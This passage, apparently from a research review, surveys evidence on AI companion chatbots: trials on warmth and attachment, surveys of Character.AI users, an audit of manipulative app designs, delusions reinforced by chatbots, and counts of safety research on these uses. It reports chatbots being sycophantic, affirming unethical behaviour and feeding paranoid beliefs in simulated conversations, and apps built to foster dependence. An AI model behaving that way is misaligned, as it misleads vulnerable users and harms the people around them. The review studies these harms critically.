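People found the warmer models less appealing over time but grew more attached to them. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. People with warm versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, while the friendliest version put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to the level of warmth that maximised attachment, so general assistants may have much the same effect as products sold as friends.

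None of this had a detectable effect on mental health. The difference in emotional health between people who used warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The difference in social health was 0.04, also indistinguishable from zero. People who talked about their feelings finished 0.06 standard deviations worse off emotionally than people who talked about politics. But when Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had had only one conversation, those who had talked about their feelings were no worse off, and those who had talked about politics were better off. This comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or a month of them. It suggests that a month of emotional talk with a chatbot did people no good, and perhaps took up time when a different conversation would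 have helped them more.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of dependence in individuals. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern known from research on addiction. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 when the warm version was combined with emotional subjects. These are high figures for a month of short chats, but the pattern is a trend in people's ratings, not a diagnosis. The study measured "wanting" by how sad people felt when conversations ended. That sadness rose mainly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access and could have been sorry about that without being dependent.

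Only one of the long trials compared a companion app with something other than a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant effect on social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The trial therefore rules out a large average effect, but it could have missed a small one in either direction.

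Guingrich and Graziano also found that, within the Replika group, people who wanted social contact more were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. This may help to identify who is most susceptible, but it does not show that Replika harmed them. The measure of impact included both helpful and harmful effects, and participants were not randomly assigned to see Replika as humanlike, so seeing it that way may not have caused the greater effect.

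All of these trials measure how the user feels, but a chatbot's advice could also harm other people. The Next Web (2026) describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March, which compared 11 models with human advisers and found the models 49% more sycophantic, even when users described unethical or harmful behaviour. In three experiments with more than 2,400 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility. People also seem to act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which participants reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, though in another experiment participants seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. The longer trials could miss harm to others, because someone who feels vindicated after a chat about a quarrel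 might score well on every scale, and the trials don't include the other person in the quarrel.

### Surveys of Character.AI users

Trials mostly recruit people who would not otherwise have used a companion app. Surveys can reach existing users, but they provide weaker evidence about cause. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI in the United States, and 237 of them also donated chat logs. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

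Heavier chatbot use overall was associated with higher well-being. But people who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots had lower well-being than others, and the gap was larger among those who used chatbots intensively or confided in them a great deal. Of the conversations in which people disclosed the most, about 61% concerned emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts.

The finding about confiding is less solid than the finding about companionship. Only 11.8% of users named companionship as their main use, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot. When the researchers identified companionship seekers by these descriptions, that group still had lower well-being, but confiding no longer made a significant difference.

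The survey took place at one time, so it can't show whether companion use lowers well-being or unhappy people seek companions. Three of the six questions used to measure well-being were also about loneliness, social support and belonging, so people who turn to a chatbot because they have few friends will score low whatever the chatbot does. Zhang and colleagues state plainly that they can't establish causation. But Stanford University (2026) announced that confiding in chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse", which is a claim about cause. The researchers also found no meaningful difference when they tested whether companion use went with a bigger drop in well-being among people with few close friends and relatives, although Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests in its headline that the harm falls on vulnerable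 people in particular. Isolated people were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and it did not appear to make up for their lack of close relationships.

In a follow-up study, *Living with AI Companions*, much the same team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. After adjusting for initial well-being, they found that chatbot use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. But heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and continued heavy use was associated with slightly lower well-being, mainly because these users spent less time with other people in person. These indirect associations were very small, between −0.02 and −0.03 in standardised units.

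The researchers interpret this as a sign that chatbots displace human company, and it is the best evidence so far that they do. But 63% of the original participants did not return for the second survey, which measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being all at once. A person whose friends moved away during the year would also show more chatbot use, less time with people and lower well-being.

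Two other projects suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may each contribute to the other. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes an exploratory study in which loneliness seemed to prompt chatbot use and use seemed to deepen later loneliness, though in one analysis more use did not lead to weaker social connection. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026), from the Finnish computing institute HIIT, reports on a study that combined users' accounts with quasi-experiments, which imitate a trial without random assignment, on social media posts. If chatbots comfort users in the evening but leave them more isolated after a year, De Freitas's trials and the surveys do not conflict.

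### How five companion apps encourage use

An app is more likely to displace other company if it is designed to keep people using it. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) audited five popular companion apps: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. One researcher followed a script on each app, signing up, using the free features, then buying and cancelling a subscription. As part of the script, the researcher also left the app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. Two researchers then independently annotated recordings of the later stages.

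The team looked for dark patterns, which are interface features that steer people's choices to benefit the company at their expense. All five apps had many. The team counted 87 instances across the apps in a single category, which covered false or misleading statements and hiding or delaying important information. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement each time the user opened a chat and suggested similar characters when the user closed it. Linky had slot-machine games, daily tasks and unprompted messages from what appeared to be other people. Replika asked about the user's mental health during sign-up, and its character kept a "diary" that made it seem to live on while the app was closed.

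Chat logs alone can't show whether a company designed its chatbot to act clingy, but if an app has a slot machine, someone at the company decided to put it there, whether or not they meant any harm.

The audit does not show how these features affect people. Its researchers sent only a few messages to each character, and a count of 87 gives a misleading button the same weight as a serious deception. Rauh and colleagues also searched 13,984 app-store reviews to see whether users had noticed the same behaviours, but complaints in reviews don't measure harm either. Randomly switching such features on and off for consenting users would show their effects. Companies run experiments like this to raise engagement, as Chai did, and could use them to measure well-being.

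### Delusions reinforced by chatbots

Some of the most serious reports concern people who developed false beliefs with a chatbot's encouragement. Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that a person and a chatbot can do something similar.

They describe a loop that begins in training. People who rate a model's answers prefer those that confirm their views, so training on these ratings makes the model agreeable. Suppose a user then says they suspect their colleagues are plotting against them. The model replies sympathetically, and the user becomes more confident and states the suspicion more strongly. The model's next answer is based on the conversation so far, including the suspicion and its own sympathetic reply, so that answer is likely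 to go further. Meanwhile, the user grows closer to the chatbot and may see less of the people who would have objected. People with psychosis may be especially at risk because they tend to form firm beliefs on little evidence.

To test the loop, the team had one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play a paranoid user and another play the chatbot in more than 300 ten-turn conversations. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. But the researchers had told the simulated users how paranoid to be and given the chatbots personas, some of which encouraged paranoia. The experiment therefore shows that the loop can occur between two language models when one is set up to encourage it, but not how often an ordinary chatbot would do so or how a human would respond.

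They have less evidence from actual patients. Two of the researchers write that they have seen similar dynamics in people with emerging psychosis and mania at British clinics, but they give no patient numbers or case histories. The rest of the evidence comes from press reports. Cause is hard to establish in such cases because a person becoming manic often talks and writes far more than usual. A long and increasingly strange chat log may therefore reflect an illness that had already begun, one the chatbot made worse, or one it set off.

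Later work still faces the problem that conversations are private. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that uses court documents from cases of alleged harm to study how each person's relationship with a chatbot developed. The team is also building simulated users. Court documents give much more detail than a newspaper story, but they exist only for cases that went badly wrong, so researchers can't use them to learn what distinguishes the people who came to harm from the many who had similar chats and did not.

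### Average effects and rare harms

Using a chatbot for a few minutes a day over three or four weeks changes adults' loneliness and mental health very little on average, if at all. Single conversations bring small but real relief. People can also become attached to a chatbot without becoming happier. The evidence on years of heavy use is much weaker and leans towards slight harm. There is no comparable evidence for teenagers, because the trials and the Character.AI surveys studied adults.

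A trial that finds a small average effect can still miss severe harm to a few people. Suppose a warm chatbot made 1% of its users worse by one standard deviation and left the rest unchanged. The average would move by 0.01 standard deviations, which is well within the margin of 0.05 either way in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

Rarer harms would probably not occur in a trial. If a chatbot set off a psychotic episode in one user in 10,000 each month (an invented rate), a trial with 981 people would have about a 9% chance of including even one case. Among a billion users, there would be 100,000 cases a month. Researchers also monitor trial participants more carefully than companies monitor customers. Kirk and colleagues rightly monitored theirs continuously, but this makes serious harm less likely in the trial than at home.

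Studies give some hints about who is at risk. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who had used companion apps before became more dependent, and people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended up lonelier. These results came from exploratory analyses with many comparisons, which will produce some findings by chance. Isolation, a tendency to become attached and psychotic illness are also different vulnerabilities, so a safeguard for one, such as a reminder to call a friend, may not help with another.

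Nobody has measured what share of chatbot users come to serious harm because of a chatbot. Reports of deaths and lawsuits involving Character.AI describe individual cases but don't give the total number of users. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of severe distress, but any group that large would include some people in distress anyway. Measuring the rate of harm requires comparing users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or who use a safer version. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* similarly concludes that researchers have documented dependence and the displacement of human company in some groups but have not quantified these effects across the population.

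Linthicum calls the net effect of AI companions an open empirical question and proposes that companies, which hold the data on real use, work with academics, who are more independent. The workshop's organisers included Anthropic staff and several of the researchers behind the Character.AI surveys, so the proposal comes from people who would take part in such work, but they are right that companies hold the data. A company could randomly give some consenting users a less clingy version of a chatbot and follow everyone for a year, with more participants than any university could recruit. Without the rates of harm such a study could measure, a critic can estimate companion apps' share of use but not their share of harm, so the attention ratio for harm remains a guess.

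## How much research these uses receive

Nobody seems to have counted the safety papers on companion apps. The closest available figures come from three counts of broader subjects. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, searched papers from large AI companies and universities for risks that arise once people are using a system. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the leading AI conferences for work on users' thinking and mental health. Silva and Oduro sorted conference papers into safety and ethics and recorded what kind of evidence each paper used.

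| Count | Papers covered | Category nearest to companion use | Papers in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | about 5,100 on generative AI, January 2020 to March 2025 | Influence on behaviour | 22 |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | about 18,000 on all AI subjects, 2025 | Users' thinking and mental health | 10 |
| Silva and Oduro | 2,182 on narrow safety, 2020 to 2025 | Studies of people, on any subject | about 24 |

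According to the table, the share is between 0.06% and 1.1%. But each category includes some papers unrelated to companionship, and the searches missed some relevant ones.

### Searching for risks in everyday use

Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI with at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at one of six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, with help from a language model. They also searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 for words connected with eight high-risk areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Those areas accounted for 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

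Both percentages are shares of all generative AI research, not of safety research. The paper also gives the proportion of each area's papers that count as safety and reliability work. Multiplying these out suggests that the eight areas make up roughly 16% of the safety papers. Quoting the 4% as a share of corporate safety research therefore overstates the gap.

The area closest to companion apps is the one Strauss and colleagues call "behavioral", with 6 corporate and 16 academic papers. Each count is about 0.4% of that group's total output, so these figures don't show companies neglecting the subject more than universities do, though the figures for medicine and misinformation do. About 38% of the behavioral papers were safety papers, so the subject makes up a little over 1% of safety research. Strauss and colleagues report that none of the 22 papers covered addiction or forming relationships.

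The search terms make that zero weaker evidence than it seems. The behavioural list consisted of forms of "sycophancy" and "persuasion", plus "addictive" and "reward-hacking". Reward hacking means that a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, which usually has little to do with the user's behaviour. The list included "addictive" but not "addiction", "companion", "attachment" or "loneliness". The month-long ChatGPT trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, both among the sampled institutions, measured loneliness and emotional dependence. It appeared in March 2025, the last month covered, but the search would have found it only if its title or abstract used one of the listed words.

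An earlier filter probably removed more. To enter the collection from the main database, a paper had to contain a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in its title or abstract. A psychologist's paper that referred only to "AI companions" would not have qualified. Nor would a paper by the makers of Chai or Replika, unless a co-author worked at one of the eleven institutions.

The 22 also includes fractions of papers, because Strauss and colleagues credited each institution according to its share of a paper's authors. A paper with two OpenAI authors out of four added half a paper to OpenAI's total. This keeps a paper with fifty authors from being counted many times, and it is why 9,439 papers become about 5,100. But it also gives less weight to collaborations with outsiders. One Stanford computer scientist working with nine psychologists from elsewhere would add a tenth of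 a paper.

A better search would find more papers, though it is hard to say how many. But the list did include sycophancy and persuasion, and 22 papers is few for eleven of the world's largest producers of AI research. The companies' behavioural papers were cited more than their papers overall, averaging about 97 citations each compared with 78, while the universities' behavioural papers averaged about 12, compared with 22 for all their papers.

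### Ten papers among 18,000

Chalkidis and Søgaard (May 2026) looked at the main conferences on machine learning and language processing, which published more than 2,000 papers on AI safety in 2025. They found only ten papers on what they call cognitive and mental health, which includes addiction and deskilling (losing a skill by leaving the task to AI). Two of these were on addiction and none were on deskilling. One of the addiction papers is a position paper that argues for regulation to prevent "digital heroin", and the other, from 2023, is about teaching a system when to suggest that its users take a break.

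This count covers more recent work than Strauss's and a far larger pool, but it also comes from a keyword search. The published word list for mental health and addiction includes "emotional", "well-being" and "dependence", which should bring in many irrelevant papers, since "dependence" is also a common term in statistics. A total of ten suggests that the actual search was much stricter. Chalkidis and Søgaard explain that they couldn't check thousands of papers by hand, so they replaced general words with specific phrases, such as "child abuse" instead of "child". Stricter phrases exclude irrelevant papers but also miss some relevant ones. The list did not include any form of "companion", "loneliness" or "sycophancy".

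The figure of 2,000 safety papers, by contrast, is probably too high, because the search keywords include "risk", which in machine learning is also a technical term for a model's expected error. Silva and Oduro, who used a narrower definition, found 1,282 safety papers for the same year at a partly different set of conferences. The count of ten came from a stricter search than the count of 2,000, so the two aren't directly comparable.

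Still, the errors would have to be enormous to change the conclusion about these conferences. If the search missed nine of every ten relevant papers, the true number would be about 100, or 5% of the safety papers. Chalkidis and Søgaard say they care more about general trends than precise numbers, which is a reasonable defence when the trend is this lopsided. They also saw a similar pattern at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability that welcomes work on people as well as models.

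### What narrow safety papers use as evidence

Keyword searches can pick up the wrong papers because "alignment" can mean giving a model human values or lining up two images. Silva and Oduro therefore had a language model read the title and abstract of each of the 69,290 papers. The first screening kept doubtful cases, and a second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue. Labels from a model of a different family matched the first screening on 98% of papers. The labels matched less reliably on whether a paper treated the subject as a main concern, but a human who reviewed 34 such disagreements judged the study's label correct in 29.

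They found 2,182 papers that were mainly about narrow safety, and recorded the methods and evidence in each. A paper could have several.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

These percentages give a rough upper limit on how many narrow safety papers studied people using chatbots for company. About 24 of the narrow safety papers in six years studied people, and about 17 drew on systems in actual use. Some of these were surely about other things, so the true number must be smaller. The limit doesn't cover papers that test companion chatbots on simulated users, or papers whose abstracts don't mention their human participants. The data also can't show how many papers studied companion chatbots, because none of the 19 safety categories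 or 20 ethics categories covers companionship or emotional reliance. A paper on a chatbot that encourages emotional reliance would have to go under a category such as alignment training or harm evaluation.

Silva and Oduro found that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people, but they counted only papers that name a harm to particular people or groups. They did not count references to catastrophic risk alone, or to "harmful content" in general. A paper on keeping a model from helping to build a biological weapon could therefore fall among the other 89%, even though its purpose is to prevent deaths. The 11% share hardly changed as the field grew, but the number of papers naming harms to particular people or groups rose from about 17 in 2020–22 to about 229 in 2023–25.

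Few safety papers in the same data are mainly about catastrophic risks, which casts some doubt on the idea that those risks took the attention that companion apps didn't get. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about four subjects that people associate with catastrophe: scheming and deception (14), evaluations of dangerous capabilities (11), controlling an untrustworthy model (2) and biological risk (1). Papers on biological risk are about as rare at these conferences as papers on Replika. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers.

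The count for catastrophe misses some relevant work because each paper got one main category. An interpretability paper written in the hope of catching a scheming model, for example, counts as interpretability. Silva and Oduro also left out preprints, workshops and company reports, where a good deal of safety work appears. Companion research, too, mostly appears in places they did not search. A low count at machine-learning conferences is therefore poor evidence by itself that either subject is neglected. It is better evidence of what those conferences publish, which is mainly technical work on models.

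Some of that technical work helps companion research without mentioning it. Kirk and colleagues' warmth trial, for example, used a steering vector, the kind of tool that interpretability researchers develop. Counting papers by subject misses this contribution. Mahari and Pataranutaporn suggest that safety methods could make chatbots less addictive, which would also mean applying existing tools to a new problem. Critics therefore shouldn't treat all 761 interpretability papers as attention lost to companion users, though someone still has to apply the methods to companion chatbots.

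### Research outside the AI conferences

Much of the missing work is in journals that Chalkidis and Søgaard cite but did not include in their count. For evidence on addiction, they cite a *Psychology & Marketing* survey of almost 600 American users of AI friendship apps, a *Technology in Society* survey of 529 members of Chinese online communities, and an *Asian Journal of Psychiatry* article proposing a "generative AI addiction syndrome". Machine-learning conferences published almost nothing on the subject while researchers in other fields were already naming a disorder, perhaps too soon, since neither standard diagnostic manual recognises it.

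Research on human-computer interaction has grown quickly as well. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), a database of findings that has since been extended, contains 1,154 papers from 2021 and 8,743 from 2025. This growth is weak evidence of more research on companions, because the most frequent subjects are AI assistance, age and trust, and the most common relationships between them concern questions such as whether a transparent system is easier to trust. But the field is large enough that even a small share of it could be many papers. If 1% of the 2025 papers were about companionship (a hypothetical share), that would be 87 papers, compared with ten at the machine-learning conferences under a broader heading.

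There doesn't seem to be a year-by-year count of companion research from 2023 to 2026, but at least nine studies date from 2026. Six are by Manoli, Chen, Namvarpour, Rauh, Kieserman and Zhang, each with colleagues. The other three are *CompanionSafe*, *Before Bringing It Up* and *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026), a study of young Character.AI users. Because this list didn't come from a search, the real number is certainly higher, and the list can't be used to measure how fast research has grown since 2023. It is still enough to rule out the claim that hardly anyone studies these products.

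A proper count would not be very expensive. Someone could search a database that covers all disciplines for product names and phrases such as "AI companion", year by year, and have two people read a sample of the results. Finding the studies that these phrases miss would be harder. Older studies tend to say "social chatbot" or "conversational agent", and leaving those terms out of the search would make a change in vocabulary look like a boom in research. It would also help to count studies of users, audits of products, and essays separately, since some of these are much more useful than others to a funder who wants to know whether the harms are real.

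Safety and ethics papers also differ in what they discuss. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers published up to July 2025. Unlike the conference counts, theirs includes preprints from 35 safety labs and individual researchers. Their list of risks puts sycophancy under safety and emotional over-reliance under ethics. In a companion app the two are connected, since a chatbot that always agrees is easier to become dependent on.

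Only 163 (4.6%) of the papers available in full engaged substantially with the other field or combined its concerns with their own, and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned ethics research. The classification is somewhat uncertain because a language model assigned the scores, and the two researchers who checked them agreed only moderately at first, then revised some of their judgements after considering the model's reasons. But an error of a few points wouldn't change the result much.

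Roytburg and Miller reached a similar conclusion from co-authorship data and also found that the existing links are fragile. About 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics researchers, so a few people changing jobs could cut many of them. Neither project covers psychology journals or the main human-computer interaction conference, so the distance between a clinical psychologist and an alignment researcher is still unmeasured. It may well be greater than the distance between two people who both publish at AI conferences.

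### The missing research on play

Even in the fields that study companion users, some uses get more attention than others. Blake and colleagues criticize research on young people and AI for concentrating on productivity, education and mental health and overlooking play. In a survey they cite, more children aged 8 to 15 said they used AI for fun (63%) than for work or study.

The researchers analysed what 4,172 people wrote on Character.AI's official server on Discord, a group-chat service. Half of the most engaged users were between 13 and 17, and 59% created their own characters. The researchers describe three broad purposes for which people used the characters: restoring their mood, exploring ideas and stories, and working out who they are. They also sorted the characters into seven types, including the Soother, which is roughly what people imagine a companion to be, and others that don't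 fit that idea, such as the Trickster and the Narrator.

Blake and colleagues also suspect that researchers mistake play for harm. They point out that Anthropic's automatic classifiers often labelled Dungeons & Dragons role-play as harmful content, and that researchers in some studies of harmful chats may have taken a teenager's trolling for real distress. If they are right, poor understanding of play inflates the recorded harms of entertainment apps and hides their benefits. It could also lead to filters that annoy role-players and do little for people who need help.

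They support the complaint with surveys and examples, not a count of papers on play. People who join a product's official server are also unusually keen, which the researchers acknowledge by calling their subjects highly engaged. The complaint still fits the long trials, which were not designed to measure enjoyment. Kieserman and colleagues studied stories on Character.AI, but their work, like Blake's, describes what people do and can't show how it affects them. Research on entertainment apps therefore describes users but includes almost no experiments.

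### Tests, trials and money

System cards are another measure of attention besides papers. In these documents, developers describe a model's abilities and risks and report the results of tests they ran before release. Chalkidis and Søgaard examined the documents for about 30 releases from 2022 to 2025 in seven series: GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Qwen, Grok and DeepSeek. They searched for keywords and then read the passages to check that each word had the relevant meaning, which makes this part of their work more reliable than the conference count.

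The documents dealt with discrimination and hate speech from the beginning. Weapons and cyberattacks became more prominent in the last two years, but mental health, deskilling and addiction received little attention. The researchers used a very low standard, counting any discussion of a risk even if there was no test. They warn, however, that public documents are an incomplete record of what companies do. For example, Anthropic published its study of emotional conversations separately from its system cards, and OpenAI did the same with its MIT trial.

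The review is also out of date for at least one company. The last OpenAI document it includes is the GPT-5 card from August 2025, and OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests. None of the seven series is sold mainly as a companion, so readers can't learn from the review what Replika or Character.AI tests before changing a character's behaviour.

A test matters more if a bad result has consequences. Many developers have a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities that would oblige the company to add safeguards. Silva and Oduro say these frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The two exceptions they name are NVIDIA's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers harm in "ordinary, non-malicious use". Cohere's wording is broad enough to include a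 user who becomes dependent on a chatbot, though Silva and Oduro's example is discrimination. Under a typical framework, a model that made many of its users dependent would not oblige the company to add safeguards, even if the model's system card reported the problem.

Governments have started to do their own research. The warmth trial by Kirk and colleagues came partly from the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that studies the risks of advanced AI, so at least one institution at the centre of the safety field has put serious effort into companionship. The trial involved up to 40,000 conversations, but it counts as one paper, the same as a position paper written in a week. Counting papers will therefore understate attention to companions if the field produces a few large trials, and overstate it if the field produces many essays.

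Measuring staff time and money would correct for this, but both are much harder to count. A grant for "human-AI interaction" may pay for a study of lonely teenagers or of radiologists reading scans, and readers can't always tell which from the title. A researcher could take a sample of companion papers, list the funders in the acknowledgements and ask them what they spent. Until someone does something similar, any statement about how much safety money goes to companion research, including that almost none does, is a guess.

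The Stanford workshop and the Carnegie Mellon team's work are among the signs that interest grew in 2026. In October, the AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference, at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and afterwards announced a common programme in *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). Chatterjee (2026), in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, described the event as the first annual conference on AI and human psychology. Lawyers, parents and campaigners attended, as well as psychologists.

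According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), the organisers of one meeting had expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who helped convene it, had surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one American state and found that two to four children in a typical classroom would rather interact with an AI than with another child. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for warning about human extinction, was a partner in the event, and one of its officers told the meeting, "We are in a public health emergency." The trials so far don't establish this campaigner's judgement, but the statement is evidence against the view that people who worry about extinction ignore chatbots.

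The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is another case. Strauss and colleagues name it as one of the places through which ideas about existential risk entered universities. In November 2026 it was a partner of the *New Directions in Research on the Psychology of Technology 2026 Conference*, whose theme was how AI changes what people find meaningful, including their sense of belonging. Partnership can range from giving a large grant to being listed on the programme, so neither event shows what share of their budgets these organisations spend on such work.

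## Comparing research attention with use: a worked calculation

Health researchers have compared research with need for more than 25 years, and much of their method also works for chatbots. Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999) established the approach in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with a study of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research. They tested which measures of disease burden predicted NIH spending on 29 common conditions. The number of cases, new or existing, was unrelated to funding, and deaths predicted it only weakly. The best predictor was the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which combines years lost to early death with healthy years lost to illness, but it explained only 39% of the variation in funding.

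Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, repeated the exercise with 2006 funding, and their data show why case counts are a poor guide to funding. North America had 17.7 million new ear infections in a year, which accounted for 35,000 DALYs, or less than a day of healthy life lost per infection. Lung cancer had 196,000 new cases and accounted for 1.4 million DALYs, or about seven years per case. A funder who allocated money by number of new cases would spend 90 times as much on ear infections as on lung cancer. A count of chatbot users has the same weakness, because it gives someone who chats for fun the same weight as someone who becomes dependent.

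DALYs explained 33% of the variation in funding in 2006, slightly less than before. On average, a disease with twice the burden of another got about 37% more money, so funding per DALY fell by nearly a third with each doubling of burden. Diseases with a high burden therefore tend to look neglected by this measure, and common uses of AI may too.

Other studies of NIH funding differ on how closely it follows disease burden. Carter and Gevorkian (2024) followed 27 conditions over more than twenty years and found almost no relationship. *New evidence on the allocation of NIH funds across diseases* covered 107 diseases in 2008 and found a strong relationship between funding and both deaths and hospital stays. The choice of diseases and measures probably explains some of the difference. The statistical methods may matter too, because Gillum and colleagues used logarithms, which reduce the influence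 of extreme cases such as AIDS, while Carter and Gevorkian looked for a straight-line relationship.

Researchers can also count papers instead of money. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, sorted 8.6 million papers into 16 groups of diseases and compared each group's share of papers with its share of the world's disease burden, measured in DALYs. The overall mismatch halved between 1999 and 2019, mostly because the disease burden shifted. When the team held the research shares at their 1999 values and let only the burden change, the mismatch fell by almost the same amount.

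A topic's share of research can fall while its ratio of research share to burden share rises. *How does academia respond to the burden of infectious and parasitic disease?* reports that infectious and parasitic diseases' share of papers fell from 17.0% to 12.8% over two decades, while their share of the disease burden fell from 24.3% to 15.0%. Dividing the share of papers by the share of burden gives a ratio that rose from 0.70 to 0.85. Research shares can also change quickly. Schmallenbach and colleagues found that respiratory infections and tuberculosis went from 3% of papers in 2019 to at least 12% in the next two years because of COVID-19.

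Nobody in this field expects a perfect match. Gillum and colleagues point out that funders also have to consider the quality of proposals and the chance of a discovery, and that more than half of NIH money goes to basic science that is hard to assign to any one disease. A low ratio is therefore a reason to look for an explanation, and it may be justified.

### The companion figure

The attention ratio applies the same calculation to AI, dividing a use's share of research by its share of exposure or harm. For research, Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten papers on cognitive and mental health among roughly 2,000 safety papers at the main AI conferences in 2025, or 0.5%. For exposure, *How People Use ChatGPT* put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages and games and role-play at 0.4%, for a total of 2.3%.

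0.5% ÷ 2.3% ≈ 0.22

On these figures, companionship and role-play get about a fifth of the research that their share of use would suggest.

An attention ratio needs a share of use, so it can't be calculated directly from the Gallup study, in which 33% of people aged 15 to 22 had used AI as a companion. Dividing 0.5% by 33% would give a far more dramatic result, about 0.015, but 33% is a share of people. One person can use AI for many things, so these shares can add up to more than 100%, unlike shares of papers or messages. In the same study, 68% had asked AI for advice, which brings the total for these two uses alone to 101%. If young people used AI in five ways each on average (an invented number), companionship would be 33 of every 500 uses, or 6.6%, and the ratio would be about 0.08.

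### What moves the result

The 2.3% figure comes from messages sent up to June 2025. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* has newer data, from 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 American adults shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Of these conversations, 22% concerned health, broadly defined, and a fifth of those were for emotional support. That makes emotional support about 4.4% of all the conversations, though it isn't quite the same as companionship.

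The table changes one part of the calculation at a time.

| Change | Share of research | Share of use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.22 |
| Count all "expressing" messages | 0.5% | 11% | 0.05 |
| Count emotional support in the US panel | 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.11 |
| Count hours, including companion websites | 0.5% | 4.4–6.4% | 0.08–0.11 |
| Count only company and role-play on Claude | 0.5% | under 0.5% | over 1 |
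| Use a narrower count of safety papers (1,282) | 0.8% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
| Count only papers on addiction | 0.05% | 2.3% | 0.02 |
| Assume the search missed nine of every ten papers | 5% | 2.3% | 2.2 |
| Add human-computer interaction research | 0.9% | 2.3% | 0.39 |

The ratio depends a good deal on the unit used. Using OpenAI's broad "expressing" category cuts it to about a quarter of its original value. The row for hours includes the roughly 28 million hours a month spent on companion websites, which can't appear in ChatGPT's logs. That row is based on an assumed 30 to 60 seconds per ChatGPT message and leaves out phone apps and other assistants.

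The ten papers also cover more than companionship. Only two concern addiction, and one of those is from 2023, so a strict count for 2025 would include only one paper. The row for Claude is misleading because it divides a broad category of research by a very narrow category of use. With one paper instead of ten, its ratio would be a little over 0.1.

Age could change the answer more than anything else in the table, but nobody can calculate by how much, because OpenAI's data leave out teenagers and the ratio would also need a count of papers about them. Health research has a similar problem. *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* found that rich and poor countries each tend to study the diseases common among their own people. Because rich countries publish far more, research can match local needs and still fit the world's needs badly.

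Adding other fields raises the ratio, but only modestly, because the added papers also increase the total. The *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* contains 8,743 papers from 2025. If 1% of them concerned companionship (a guess), the combined count would be 97 papers out of 10,743, or 0.9%. A guess of 2.7%, which is plausible, would bring the ratio to 1. Many of the 8,743 papers have nothing to do with harm, and leaving them out of the total would raise the ratio further.

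### The same calculation for medicine and coding

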